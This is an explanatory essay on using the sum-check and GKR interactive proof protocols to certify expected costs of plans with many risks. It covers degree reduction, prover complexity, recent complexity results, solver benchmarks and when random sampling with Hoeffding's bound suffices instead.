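The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the proof can take one term at a time, such as 40x1x2x3. The product x1x2x3 is 1 if all three risks happen and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that all three happen. If the risks are independent, this is the product of their probabilities, which is also what we get by substituting the probabilities for x1, x2 and x3.

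*The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation* (Juma, Rackoff and colleagues, 2007) proves the case in which every probability is 1/2. The same argument works for other probabilities, but not for dependent risks. In the version of the plan where the second risk depends on the first, each risk has the same overall probability as before, so the single evaluation would still give 20 instead of 20.94.

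We can use the same fact to count solutions when each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, the polynomial (a + b − ab)(1 − c) equals 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and multiplying by the 8 possible settings gives the correct count of 3.

### Why a prover is still necessary

If every cost came with a short multilinear extension, the verifier could work out the expected cost alone. But the usual replacements don't produce one when a variable occurs more than once. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" becomes

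(a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac).

At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), both brackets are 3/4, so the product is 9/16, which would mean the formula has 4.5 solutions, but it has 4. Multiplying out the brackets produces terms with a². When a is 0 or 1, a² equals a, so we can replace a² with a, and the polynomial simplifies to ac + b − ab. This is the multilinear extension, and its value at the same point is 1/2, which gives the correct count.

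Multiplying out is easy with three variables, but the number of terms can double with each additional bracket. A polynomial with many terms can still be quick to evaluate. The product (1 + x1)(1 + x2)…(1 + x60) has 2^60 terms when multiplied out, but evaluating it as written takes only 60 additions and 59 multiplications. For some short formulas, however, there seems to be no quick way to evaluate the multilinear form.

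Suppose you can evaluate a polynomial at any point, including points such as (5, 3, 7), but can't see how it is built. Juma and colleagues show that one evaluation is enough to find its sum over all zeros and ones if no variable has a power above 1, but that if squares may occur, you need 2^n evaluations in the worst case, as many as there are scenarios. Their proof covers arbitrary polynomials, and the paper leaves open whether those that come from short formulas need fewer evaluations.

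A related theorem from November 2026, VP ≠ VNP, states in essence that some polynomials with short arithmetic circuits have no short circuit for their sum over all settings of zeros and ones. An arithmetic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants by additions and multiplications, and may reuse intermediate results. It is short if its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. Valiant conjectured the theorem in the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 and OpenAI released another later the same day. Both proofs concern the permanent, the sum of products that was also the subject of the first sum-check protocol.

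It follows that some polynomials with short circuits have multilinear extensions without short circuits. If every such extension had a short circuit, we could compute any of these sums with a short circuit, by evaluating the extension with 1/2 in place of each summed variable and multiplying by the number of settings of those variables. The permanent would then have a short circuit, which the theorem rules out.

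For a table with n rows, the proven lower bounds grow faster than every fixed power of n but are far from exponential, while the best known circuits have size about 2^n. Anthropic's bound is 2 to the power of a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The theorem also covers only additions and multiplications, so it doesn't settle what ordinary computers can do, as Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity.

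Many plans have a short multilinear cost, and if their risks are also independent, nobody needs a prover. The simplest example is a budget that only adds up separate items, each triggered by its own risk. The protocol is useful for plans whose risks interact so much that nobody can find a short multilinear form for the cost.

### Why the degree grows

The degree of a product is the sum of the degrees of its factors. In a formula, a variable's degree is at most the number of times it appears. In a program, the degree can be much higher than that count, because the program can compute a result once and use it repeatedly.

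A project model might work out each month's state from the previous month's, using a rule of the form "if t, then A, otherwise B", where t, A and B all depend on the previous month's state. As a polynomial, the rule is tA + (1 − t)B. This multiplies two expressions that each have the previous month's degree, so the degree can double every month. It could reach 4,096 after 12 months and more than a billion after 30. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that the degree can be exponential in the height of a circuit.

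With a degree of a billion, the prover would have to send a billion numbers in a single round, which makes the protocol impractical.

### Lowering the degree as you go

Since x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, replacing every power of x by x itself leaves all the values that matter unchanged. Couillard and colleagues call this degree reduction. If p is a polynomial that contains x, the reduced version is

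(1 − x) · p(with x = 0) + x · p(with x = 1).

The operation replaces p with the straight line through its values at 0 and 1. The verifier can't simply apply the operation to the whole program, because that would mean constructing the multilinear extension, but it can ask the prover for help with one variable at a time.

The formula with 4 solutions shows how this works. The prover claims that the multilinear extension of (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac) has the value 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Only a occurs twice, so only a needs reducing. The prover sets b and c to 1/2 and sends what remains before reduction:

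1/2 + a/4 − a²/4.

The verifier evaluates the prover's polynomial at a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1/2 both times. The line through these two points also equals 1/2 at a = 1/2, so the claim passes. The verifier then draws a random challenge for a, say 5, where the polynomial equals −9/2. Finally, it puts a = 5 and b = c = 1/2 into the original formula and gets 3 × (−3/2) = −9/2, so it accepts the count of 4. Modulo a prime, each of these fractions stands for a whole number, as 4/3 stood for 3 modulo 5.

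The verifier catches a false claim here for the same reason as in the basic protocol. This example needed one round instead of three because b and c each occur only once.

For larger circuits, Couillard and colleagues insert reductions after every "and" and every "or". The verifier starts with the claim about the final result and works back toward the inputs. No polynomial in the exchange has a degree above 2. The soundness error is at most 4nS/p for n variables and a circuit with S parts. With 60 variables, 10,000 parts and p = 2^61 − 1, this bound is about one in a trillion. Their protocol counts solutions, so it starts at (1/2, …, 1/2). Starting at the vector of probabilities instead would check how likely a condition is to hold when the risks are independent. Multiplying that probability by the condition's penalty gives the item's expected cost.

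### Turning intermediate results into variables

The other remedy is to treat the program's intermediate results as if they were additional uncertain factors. Suppose a program computes z = "a and b" and uses z in several later steps. We make z a variable of its own and multiply the whole polynomial by the test

zab + (1 − z)(1 − ab).

The test is 1 if z has the correct value and 0 otherwise, so a setting with a wrong value adds nothing to the sum. The sum now runs over all settings of the inputs *and* the intermediate results, but for each scenario exactly one setting of the intermediate results passes all the tests, so the total is the same as before.

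The degree no longer builds up from step to step, because each variable occurs only in its own test and in the tests of the steps that use it directly. For the monthly model, the degree stays the same however many months the model covers.

A result that many steps use still has a high degree, but copying can lower it. Juma and colleagues work this out for formulas in which each variable occurs three times. They give each occurrence its own copy, say a, b and c, and multiply by a test that all three are equal:

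abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

Each copy occurs once in the original formula and once in the equality test, so the degree is 2. There are three times as many variables but the same number of solutions. This method can't get below degree 2, because if anyone could always reach degree 1 in the same way, counting solutions would become easy.

### How many variables does a real model need?

For a rough count, suppose a spreadsheet has 60 yes/no inputs and 500 formula cells that work on 32-digit binary numbers. Of these cells, 400 add or compare and 100 multiply. Adding two such numbers column by column produces 32 result digits and 32 carries, so each addition needs 64 new variables. A comparison is a subtraction and needs about as many. A multiplication takes nearly a thousand one-digit additions with two output digits each, or about 2,000 variables. It also uses every digit of both numbers 32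 times, and copying the digits for these uses adds roughly another 2,000 variables.

There are about 425,000 variables in total, nearly all of them for the multiplications. The exchange needs one round for each variable, and the polynomial has a degree of about 3 in each. With the 630-digit prime from before, the messages would total around 170 megabytes. That is a lot more than 20 kilobytes, but an ordinary internet connection can handle it.

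This estimate assumes that the model breaks every number into digits, but it often doesn't need to. If a cell only feeds into the final total, the polynomial can add and multiply its value directly. A result has to be split into digits only if a later comparison, cap or table lookup depends on it. A spreadsheet with a few dozen "if" conditions on yes/no factors may need no additional variables.

A neural network needs far more variables. It is a program that computes its output through many layers of multiplications and additions with fixed numbers called weights. Suppose the cost function is a network that uses 8-digit binary numbers and keeps its running totals in 32 digits. Each weight then takes 56 one-digit additions for the multiplication and 32 to add the result to a running total. Each of these 88 additions outputs two digits, and each digit needs a variable, so each weight needs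 176 variables, not counting copies. A small network with a million weights needs 176 million variables, and a language model with 7 billion weights needs about 1.2 trillion to process one word fragment.

Systems that check neural networks use far fewer variables. They store the network's numbers in tables and treat each table as a function of an entry's position. In a table of 7 billion entries, each position can be written with 33 binary digits, so the table's multilinear extension has 33 variables. *Sable* (2026) checks the exact output of large language models with sum-checks over such tables. *VRMaaS* (2026) uses similar checks for the matrix multiplications and additions in reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers.

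These sums run over positions in tables that the prover fills in by running the network on one input, so the sums can show that the network assigned a certain cost to one scenario. To check an average over 2^60 scenarios in the same way, the prover would need tables for all of them.

### What the verifier must know for itself

At the end of the exchange, the verifier evaluates the product of a scenario's probability and cost at a random point, so it needs its own reliable version of both. Because the translation into a polynomial is mechanical, the verifier can do it itself from the program and the probability tables. If the prover did it, the verifier would have to check every replacement and every consistency test.

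The protocol can't detect a formula that describes the wrong plan. If the prover is allowed to supply the probabilities, it can enter 1/8 instead of 1/4 for the first risk in the three-risk plan, which lowers the expected cost from 20 to 16.875. The prover can then answer every question about that figure truthfully, and the verifier will accept it. The protocol also wouldn't detect a penalty left out of the cost formula.

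## How much work must the party making the claim do?

The prover does far more work than the verifier. It must compute the exact total, because even a slightly wrong total makes the claim false. It must then compute the correct polynomial for every round.

The prover could not get through the protocol just by hearing the right answer from someone else. Suppose it knows only that the three-risk plan has an expected cost of 20, so the total is 640. In round 1 it must split 640 correctly into 330 and 310. After the challenge 5, it needs the sum of g(5, x2, x3) over the settings of x2 and x3, which no list of scenarios contains.

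### Working through a table

The simplest prover lists every scenario. For the three-risk plan it keeps a table of weights and a table of costs, and gets 640 by multiplying them row by row and adding up. When the challenge r for x1 arrives, it merges the rows that differ only in x1:

new entry = (1 − r) × (entry for x1 = 0) + r × (entry for x1 = 1).

This works because neither the weight nor the cost contains x1², so each is a straight line in x1 once x2 and x3 have fixed values. With r = 5, the eight rows become four:

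| x2, x3 | Weights for x1 = 0, 1 | Weight at 5 | Costs for x1 = 0, 1 | Cost at 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9, 3 | −21 | 10, 30 | 110 | −2,310 |
| 0, 1 | 3, 1 | −7 | 10, 30 | 110 | −770 |
| 1, 0 | 9, 3 | −21 | 10, 30 | 110 | −2,310 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 1 | −7 | 40, 100 | 340 | −2,380 |

The products add up to −7,770, which is s1(5) from the worked example. The prover uses the same rule to find the polynomial s1. Setting r to 2 gives −510, and the three values 330, 310 and −510 determine the quadratic.

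Each challenge halves the tables, so the prover handles fewer than 2 × 2^n rows in all. At a billion rows a second, the times are:

| Risks | Rows over all rounds | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 2 seconds | 2 microseconds |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 years | 38 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10^30 | 80 trillion years | 80 million years |

The prover runs out of memory before it runs out of time. With 60 risks and 8 bytes per entry, the two tables would fill 18 million terabytes. A prover with a short formula can compute each row when it needs it instead of storing the tables, but this multiplies the running time by roughly the length of the formula.

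In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) make a similar estimate for logical formulas. A prover that checks ten million settings of the variables per second can handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes.

### How hard is the exact total?

A cleverer prover might not have to go through every scenario. In general, a prover that could compute exact totals quickly could also answer the verifier quickly. A polynomial of degree 2 is determined by three values, and each value is a sum of whole numbers that the prover can compute one by one. Such a sum is itself a count, for the same reason as the expected cost in the ticket example. For 60 risks, the whole exchange therefore requires 180 counts, each over fewer scenarios than the original one, so the prover's task is essentially as hard as counting.

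Some counting problems have shortcuts. The permanent of a 30 × 30 table is a sum of 30! products, about 2.7 × 10^32, but Valiant already knew a method that takes about 2^30 steps, or a billion, times a small power of 30. The number of steps still roughly doubles with each added row.

Counting can be hard even when the plan is simple. Suppose a project needs many components, each available from two suppliers, and some suppliers provide several components. Each supplier independently has even odds of delivering, and the project succeeds if every component arrives from at least one of its two suppliers. The probability of success is then the number of solutions of a formula of the form "(a or b) and (b or c) and …", divided by 2^n, where n is the number of suppliers. One solution is obvious, since the project succeeds if all the suppliers deliver, but counting all the solutions of such formulas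 is #P-complete, as Valiant noted.

The protocol needs the total only modulo p, but this doesn't make the total easier to compute, because p is larger than the total. Even a tiny modulus seldom makes a permanent easier to compute. Valiant found a fast method for permanents modulo 2, 4, 8 or any other fixed power of two. But a fast method modulo 3 would make it easy to factor large numbers, which much of today's cryptography assumes is hard.

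Expected costs can be just as hard to compute when the costs vary continuously. Suppose each of k expenses is an independent, uniformly distributed random fraction of its maximum, and the planner pays whatever exceeds a fixed budget. Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015) prove in *A Comment on “Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems”* that computing the expected overrun to very high accuracy is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P.

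Their proof uses expected overruns to calculate a whole number that is #P-hard to compute. Raising the budget by a small amount h lowers the expected overrun by about h times the probability of an overrun, so the expected overruns at two nearly equal budgets give the probability of staying within budget. The #P-hard number comes from solving a set of linear equations built from this probability at k + 1 slightly different budgets. Among the selections of expenses that fit the budget when each costs its maximum, it is the number with an even number of items minus the number with an odd number.

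The theorem replaced a flawed proof from 2006 that many researchers had relied on. The older argument equated 1 minus the expected overrun with a volume. For four expenses of at most 1 each and a budget of 1, that difference is −1/120, but a volume can't be negative.

The theorem applies only to extremely accurate calculations. With ten expenses that each have a maximum of 1, the error must be below about 10^−59. A planner who wants the overrun to the nearest cent can ignore the theorem, but a prover in the sum-check protocol needs an exact value.

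A related result by Hanasusanto and colleagues requires less extreme accuracy. Suppose k tasks finish at independent random times, again uniformly distributed, and some tasks must finish before certain others. The probability that the tasks finish in a permissible order is the number of permissible orders divided by k!. An estimate of this probability with an error below 1/(2 × k!) is enough to determine the number of permissible orders exactly, and computing that number is #P-hard. For ten tasks, the required accuracy is about one in seven million.

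### Evaluating a plan and finding one

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies plans as sequences of actions with uncertain effects. In its sand castle example, digging a moat succeeds with probability 1/2. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time.

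Evaluating a short plan takes a few lines. If you dig once and then try to build twice, the first attempt succeeds with probability 3/8. You then have a 1/8 chance of having a moat but no castle and a 1/2 chance of having neither, so the second attempt adds 1/16 + 1/8, for a total of 9/16, or 36/64. If you instead try to build three times without digging, the probability of success is 1 − (3/4)^3 = 37/64, so the moat isn't quite worth the time.

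This is easy because the beach has only four states. A domain with 60 yes/no facts has 2^60 states, even though a short set of rules may describe how each action changes them. Littman and colleagues show that, for such domains, it is PP-complete to decide whether a given sequence of actions reaches its goal with more than a given probability. PP contains the yes/no questions about whether more than half of all candidates pass a quick test. Seinosuke Toda proved that a machine that could answer PP questions instantly would be as powerful as one that could instantly compute any count in #P.

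*Finding* a sequence that is good enough appears to be harder still. Littman and colleagues prove this problem complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with the power of PP. A prover defending only the expected cost of a given plan doesn't need this extra power.

These results show that a fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of #P, but they don't rule out that such a method exists. It would also give fast methods for the entire polynomial hierarchy, which #P covers by another theorem of Toda's that Fortnow recalls on Computational Complexity. The hierarchy consists of problems whose statements alternate between "for all" and "there exists" any fixed number of times. With such a method, the verifier could compute the expected cost itself and wouldn't need a prover.

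### What changed in autumn 2026

Until October 2026, many hardness results rested on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has a solution when each of its clauses offers at most three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, any method for 3-SAT on n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0. A method that needs fewer steps than this for every such c is called subexponential. For example, 2^(n/log n) is subexponential but still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

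AI systems at two companies refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its model's algorithm on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later and presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms count solutions exactly, so they are directly relevant to the prover's task.

OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for any prover that will ever exist. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version with the best bound tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables, a number with about three billion digits. Szeider's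 calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm.

Even a subexponential algorithm that was fast at ordinary sizes might not help with a realistic cost model, because a 3-SAT formula has variables for the intermediate results of the program it came from as well as for the inputs. The spreadsheet in the earlier estimate had 60 yes/no inputs, but its formula had about 425,000 variables because every digit had its own. Trying all the inputs takes 2^60 runs of the spreadsheet. To do better, an algorithm working on the formula would have to reduce the exponent from 425,000 to below 60, a factor of about 7,000.

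Since the refutation, nobody can cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that the prover's work must grow like 2^(cn). As Szeider puts it, the assumption behind every lower bound of this kind is false. The bounds might still be true for other reasons.

However, the theorem VP ≠ VNP, from November 2026, rules out one general shortcut for the prover. The table-based prover only adds and multiplies, and for some sums no short arrangement of additions and multiplications can replace the table. According to Aaronson, the result holds in every field except those where 1 + 1 = 0, so it covers arithmetic modulo any odd prime.

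But a real prover can do more than add and multiply, and Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker pure arithmetic may be. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-complete, even if the formula has only two layers of "and" and "or". The corresponding question for an arithmetic circuit is whether the circuit's polynomial is anything other than zero, which can be tested quickly by evaluating it at random points.

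The lower bound is also weak at practical sizes. If the unspecified constant factor in the exponent of Anthropic's bound were 1, a circuit for a 60 × 60 permanent would need at least about 1,600 parts, fewer than the 3,600 entries it has to read.

Neither result settles whether the problems in #P have polynomial-time algorithms. Anyone who can count solutions can tell whether there are any, so such algorithms would imply P = NP. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. By his figures, the probability that polynomial-time algorithms for #P exist is at most 4%.

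### When knowing the answer is not enough

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy for some plans. Modern solvers handle many large formulas by exploiting their structure. A prover could try the same shortcuts, but a shortcut that gives the total may not help in the later rounds.

Take a formula of the form "a and not a and F", where F is long and complicated. It obviously has no solutions, so the prover can claim a total of 0 without looking at F. The polynomial for the protocol is a(1 − a) times the polynomial for F. If F has N solutions, the honest message in round 1 is

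s1(X) = N · X(1 − X).

The values at 0 and 1 are both 0, as they should be, but the prover can't write down the polynomial without knowing N. So it has to count the solutions of F to defend a claim that anyone can see is true. You could delete the contradiction by hand here, but most contradictions are harder to spot.

Couillard and colleagues say interactive proofs had found no use in automated reasoning because of this kind of prover. They propose looking for "efficiently certifying" algorithms, which produce everything the prover has to send in the course of finding the answer, with at most a polynomial amount of extra work.

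### Binary decision diagrams

Their first such algorithm uses binary decision diagrams, or BDDs. A BDD is a flowchart that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges parts that would continue the same way. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)", the BDD can test a first. If a is true, the answer depends only on c, and if a is false, only on b.

A BDD translates directly into a polynomial. Each question about a variable x becomes x times the "true" branch plus 1 − x times the "false" branch, so the example becomes

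ac + (1 − a)b.

This is the multilinear extension ac + b − ab from before. It equals 35 − 12 = 23 at a random point such as (5, 3, 7). Couillard and colleagues prove that every BDD represents a multilinear polynomial in this way. Evaluating that polynomial at any point, including the vector of probabilities, takes one short calculation per question in the flowchart.

Partway through degree reduction, the verifier also asks about polynomials of degree 2. The prover gets these from the construction of the BDD. To combine two flowcharts with "and", it works down from the top one variable at a time. Partway through, the upper levels are finished and lead to pairs of smaller flowcharts that still have to be combined. The polynomials of these partly combined flowcharts are the ones the verifier asks about, so the prover only has to evaluate a flowchart it has already built.

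Couillard and colleagues implemented the method in a program, blic, and tested it on 172 formulas with "for all" and "there exists", all of them false, from a 2022 solver competition. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, blic solved 96. Two other solvers that produce checkable proofs solved 87 and 91, and one that produces no proofs solved 98. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as computing the BDDs, and the soundness error never exceeded about one in 800 million.

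In a separate test, the formulas described a domino-placing game of increasing size. The rival here is PGBDDQ, which also uses BDDs but writes out a conventional proof:

| Game size | blic: solve and certify | PGBDDQ: solve and write proof | blic: verify | PGBDDQ: check proof | blic: data sent | PGBDDQ: proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 3.7 s | 0.01 s | 3.8 s | 1.2 MiB | 8.5 MiB |
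| 25 | 1.6 s | 261 s | 0.14 s | 239 s | 24 MiB | 567 MiB |
| 40 | 25 s | 4,864 s | 0.95 s | 5,141 s | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |

The comparison somewhat overstates blic's advantage, because PGBDDQ is written in Python, a slower language, and stores its proofs as plain text. But blic's verification time also grows more slowly, rising about 95-fold from size 10 to size 40, while the time to check PGBDDQ's proofs rises more than 1,300-fold.

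The approach works only as long as the BDDs stay small. Suppose a plan has 30 critical parts, each with a main supplier and a backup, and it fails if both suppliers of any one part fail. If the BDD tests each backup right after its main supplier, it needs 60 decision nodes. If it tests all the main suppliers first, it needs a separate branch for each combination of main suppliers that could fail, and it grows to about two billion nodes. The better order is obvious here, but some functions have a large BDD in every order. Because of this limitation, Couillard and colleagues left out a category of competition formulas with many variables, on which BDD-based solvers do poorly.

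### Proofs by resolution

The best solvers for ordinary logical formulas use methods other than BDDs, usually ones based on resolution, which combines the clauses "x or A" and "not x or B" into "A or B". If a series of these steps produces an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, the formula has no solutions. The Davis-Putnam procedure, from the 1960s, eliminates one variable at a time by combining every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x".

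Czerner, Esparza and Krasotin found a way for a prover to follow this procedure. With the usual translation into polynomials, no operation on the polynomial matches the elimination of x. They therefore use an unusual one, in which 0 stands for true. The variable x becomes 1 − x, "not x" becomes x³, "or" becomes multiplication and "and" becomes addition. The two clauses above turn into

(1 − x)A + x³B = Bx³ − Ax + A.

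Now B is the coefficient of x³ and −A is the coefficient of x, so the prover and the verifier can read off A and B and multiply them to get AB, which stands for "A or B". If "not x" had become plain x, the polynomial would have been A + (B − A)x, and with many clauses added together, nobody could tell from it what to multiply.

The resulting program proved that 79 of 108 test formulas have no solutions, with a limit of 20 minutes each. Its verifier was about four orders of magnitude faster than a conventional check of the same Davis-Putnam proofs, and never took longer than 0.2 milliseconds. Certification slowed the prover by a nearly constant factor, but the Davis-Putnam procedure itself is slow. Czerner and colleagues report that the modern solver kissat found its own proofs for the same formulas about five orders of magnitude faster than their prover did.

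A protocol from November 2026 works with any resolution proof, including the much shorter ones that newer solvers find. Czerner and colleagues tested it on 2,890 formulas with up to 250 variables, and all but 16 finished within an hour. The provers took about 150 times as long as picosat, the solver that supplied the proofs. For the larger formulas, the verifier was about a thousand times faster than a conventional checker, and the provers sent about a thousandth of the data.

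This protocol needs two provers that can't communicate, but the verifier can't ensure that they don't. The authors therefore recommend it as protection against errors but not against an adversary. Their implementation also omits one of the protocol's tests and assumes the prover holds data of the right form.

A more basic obstacle for expected costs is that they require an exact count of solutions, while the two resolution protocols certify only that a formula has none. Of the three programs, only blic uses a protocol that can certify counts, and it handles them only up to the size of its prime, 2^61 − 1.

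### When the total has a fast algorithm

Some expected costs are sums over astronomically many scenarios and still easy to compute. Consider a ten-year project that is in one of 1,024 states each month. The probabilities for the next month depend only on the current state. There are 1,024^120, or about 10^361, possible histories, but nobody has to list them. Let v_t(y) be the expected cost from month t onward if the project is in state y. Then

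v_t(y) = c(y) + Σ M(y, z) · v_(t+1)(z), summed over all 1,024 states z,

where c(y) is the cost of a month in state y and M(y, z) is the probability of moving from y to z. Starting from the last month and working backward, the prover needs about 126 million multiplications.

A verifier that can't do even this much work can check the result with one small sum-check per month. Ten binary digits are enough to number the states, so each table becomes a function of ten yes/no variables and has a multilinear extension. Both sides of the equation for v_t are multilinear in the digits of y and agree at every string of zeros and ones, so they agree at every other point.

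The verifier starts with the claimed value of v_1 at the project's initial state. Ten rounds of sum-check over the digits of z reduce this to a claim about v_2 at a random point. Ten more rounds reduce that to a claim about v_3, and so on. After 1,200 rounds, the remaining claim is about the costs after the last month, which the verifier knows.

In the final step for each month, the verifier has to evaluate M at a random point itself. If M is a list of a million probabilities, doing this 120 times is as much work as the original calculation. The protocol saves work if M comes from a short set of rules, like the ones for the sand castle, which the verifier can evaluate in a few hundred steps.

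The probabilities also make the numbers long. If each probability is given to a tenth of a percent, a calculation over 120 months requires a prime with about 1,230 binary digits, and the prover sends around 550 kilobytes.

The GKR protocol extends this idea from monthly tables to any calculation made of additions and multiplications. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced it in 2008, and it takes its name from their initials. It arranges the calculation in layers, so that each step uses only results from the layer below. If W(z) is the result of step z and V(a) is the result of step a one layer down, then

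W(z) = Σ [add(z, a, b) · (V(a) + V(b)) + mult(z, a, b) · V(a) · V(b)], summed over all pairs a, b.

Here add(z, a, b) is 1 if step z adds the results of a and b, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. A sum-check turns a claim about W into claims about V at two random points. The verifier merges these into one claim with the trick Lund and colleagues used for the permanent, then moves down a layer. At the bottom layer, it evaluates the inputs itself.

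The sum for a layer with a million steps runs over a trillion pairs for each step, but almost all the terms are 0. The prover can skip these zero terms, and in the best current versions its total work is proportional to the number of steps in the original calculation. The verifier's work depends mainly on the number of layers and the length of the input, as long as the pattern of connections is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate add and mult quickly.

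Certifying a result with GKR takes little work compared with calculating it, but GKR can't shorten the calculation. For a plan with 60 interdependent risks and no known shortcut, the calculation takes at least 2^60 steps.

### How fast are provers on listed data?

Much of the recent engineering concerns sums over tables that the prover already holds. For a product of two tables, such as weights and costs, the prover needs about four multiplications per row in total. A table of a billion rows takes about four billion multiplications, which a large server can do in seconds if the numbers fit into a single machine word. Longer numbers are much slower to multiply. The 630-digit prime for 60 risks, with probabilities given to a tenth of a percent, fills ten words, and multiplying two numbers of that length takes at least a hundred word-sized multiplications.

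Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, reduce the prover's work in several ways. The original table entries are often 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, much shorter than the random challenges, so their prover works with the short numbers for as long as possible. They also use fewer multiplications for products of many tables and describe a version that needs little memory when the prover can generate the rows one after another.

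They tested the methods in Jolt, a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. One component became more than ten times faster and used less than a tenth of the memory, and part of another ran 1.7 to 2.2 times faster. Besides running the sum-checks, the prover in such a system must commit to its data so that it can't change the tables after seeing the challenges. Thaler counts committing as one of the two tasks that dominate the prover's work.

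These gains matter a great deal for an average over a billion recorded transactions, where the table has 30 variables and the prover was already fast enough to be useful. They matter much less for a plan whose table doubles with each new risk, because a prover ten times faster can handle only three more risks in the same time.

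## When would random sampling do as well?

A verifier that can draw random scenarios and calculate the cost of each can estimate the expected cost without a prover. For many plans this is the better method, because it works with an unmodified spreadsheet and nobody has to compute an exact total over 2^60 scenarios first.

To draw a scenario, the verifier goes through the risks one at a time and uses a random number to decide whether each occurs, according to its probability. If the risks form a Bayesian network, it takes them in an order where every factor comes after the ones it depends on. It then calculates what the plan costs in that scenario, repeats the whole process many times and takes the average.

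### How many scenarios are enough?

Wassily Hoeffding published the standard answer in 1963. Suppose every cost lies between 0 and B, the true expected cost is μ, and A is the average over m independent draws. Then

Pr(|A − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−2mt²/B²).

MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the bound for sums, and dividing the sum by m gives this form for averages. For costs between 0 and 100 and an error of at most 1, the right-hand side is 2 · e^(−m/5,000). For 99% confidence, this must be at most 0.01, so m must be at least 5,000 × ln 200, which rounds up to 26,492 scenarios.

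The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of risks. The same 26,492 draws are enough for 2^60 scenarios or 2^1000, although each draw takes longer when there are more risks. A spreadsheet that takes a millisecond per scenario finishes in under half a minute.

Random sampling needs few extra scenarios to increase confidence. The sum-check protocol's soundness error for 60 variables of degree 2 was about 1 in 19 quadrillion, and sampling reaches the same confidence with about 191,000 scenarios. Increasing precision takes many more, because the number of scenarios grows with the square of B/t. An error of at most 0.01 instead of 1 takes 265 million scenarios. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved that no general sampling method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

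Particular plans often need fewer draws than Hoeffding's bound gives, because the bound uses only the range of the costs and not how they spread within it. For example, the three-risk plan has an expected cost of 20. If a prover claims 19, the verifier needs an error below 0.5 to tell the two apart. The costs run from 10 to 100, so the bound gives 85,833 draws. Their standard deviation is only about 18, so the usual normal approximation gives about 8,600.

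An exact answer is also often more precise than the inputs justify. If the first risk in that plan has a probability of 26% rather than 25%, the expected cost rises by 0.25. A planner who knows the probabilities only to the nearest percentage point learns little from an expected cost that is exact to the cent.

The verifier must draw its scenarios after the planner has fixed the plan, because a planner who knew the sample in advance could place the losses in scenarios outside it. With this precaution, Hoeffding's bound holds for any plan with costs in the stated range, including one designed to mislead.

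### Losses too rare to turn up

Suppose that a plan usually costs between 0 and 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^9. This chance adds 1,000 to the expected cost, far more than all the other outcomes combined. A sample of 26,492 scenarios misses the loss with probability (1 − 10^−6)^26,492, or about 97%. The average is then about 1,000 too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the error. If the loss appears once, it adds about 37,700 to the average, making it much too high, so no sample of this size can give an average close to the true expected cost.

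This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's bound, because B is now 10^9. For an error of 1 at 99% confidence, the bound requires about 2.6 × 10^18 scenarios, more than twice the number in a plan with 60 risks. In *A Sample of Samplers*, Goldreich calls a bounded range essential because without one there may be no reasonable approximation.

A rough estimate takes fewer draws. The number of losses in a sample typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. If the verifier expects 100 losses, the typical deviation is 10, a relative standard error of 10%. At one loss per million scenarios, expecting 100 losses takes about 10^8 draws. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and estimate that an event with probability 10^−9 requires about 10^11 draws.

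Whether 10^8 scenarios is a lot depends on how quickly the verifier can price each one. At a billion a second, pricing them all takes a tenth of a second, so a one-in-a-million loss isn't much of an obstacle to random sampling. At a millisecond each, 10^8 scenarios take 28 hours and 10^11 take more than three years. With language models, every draw requires a new run of the model, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

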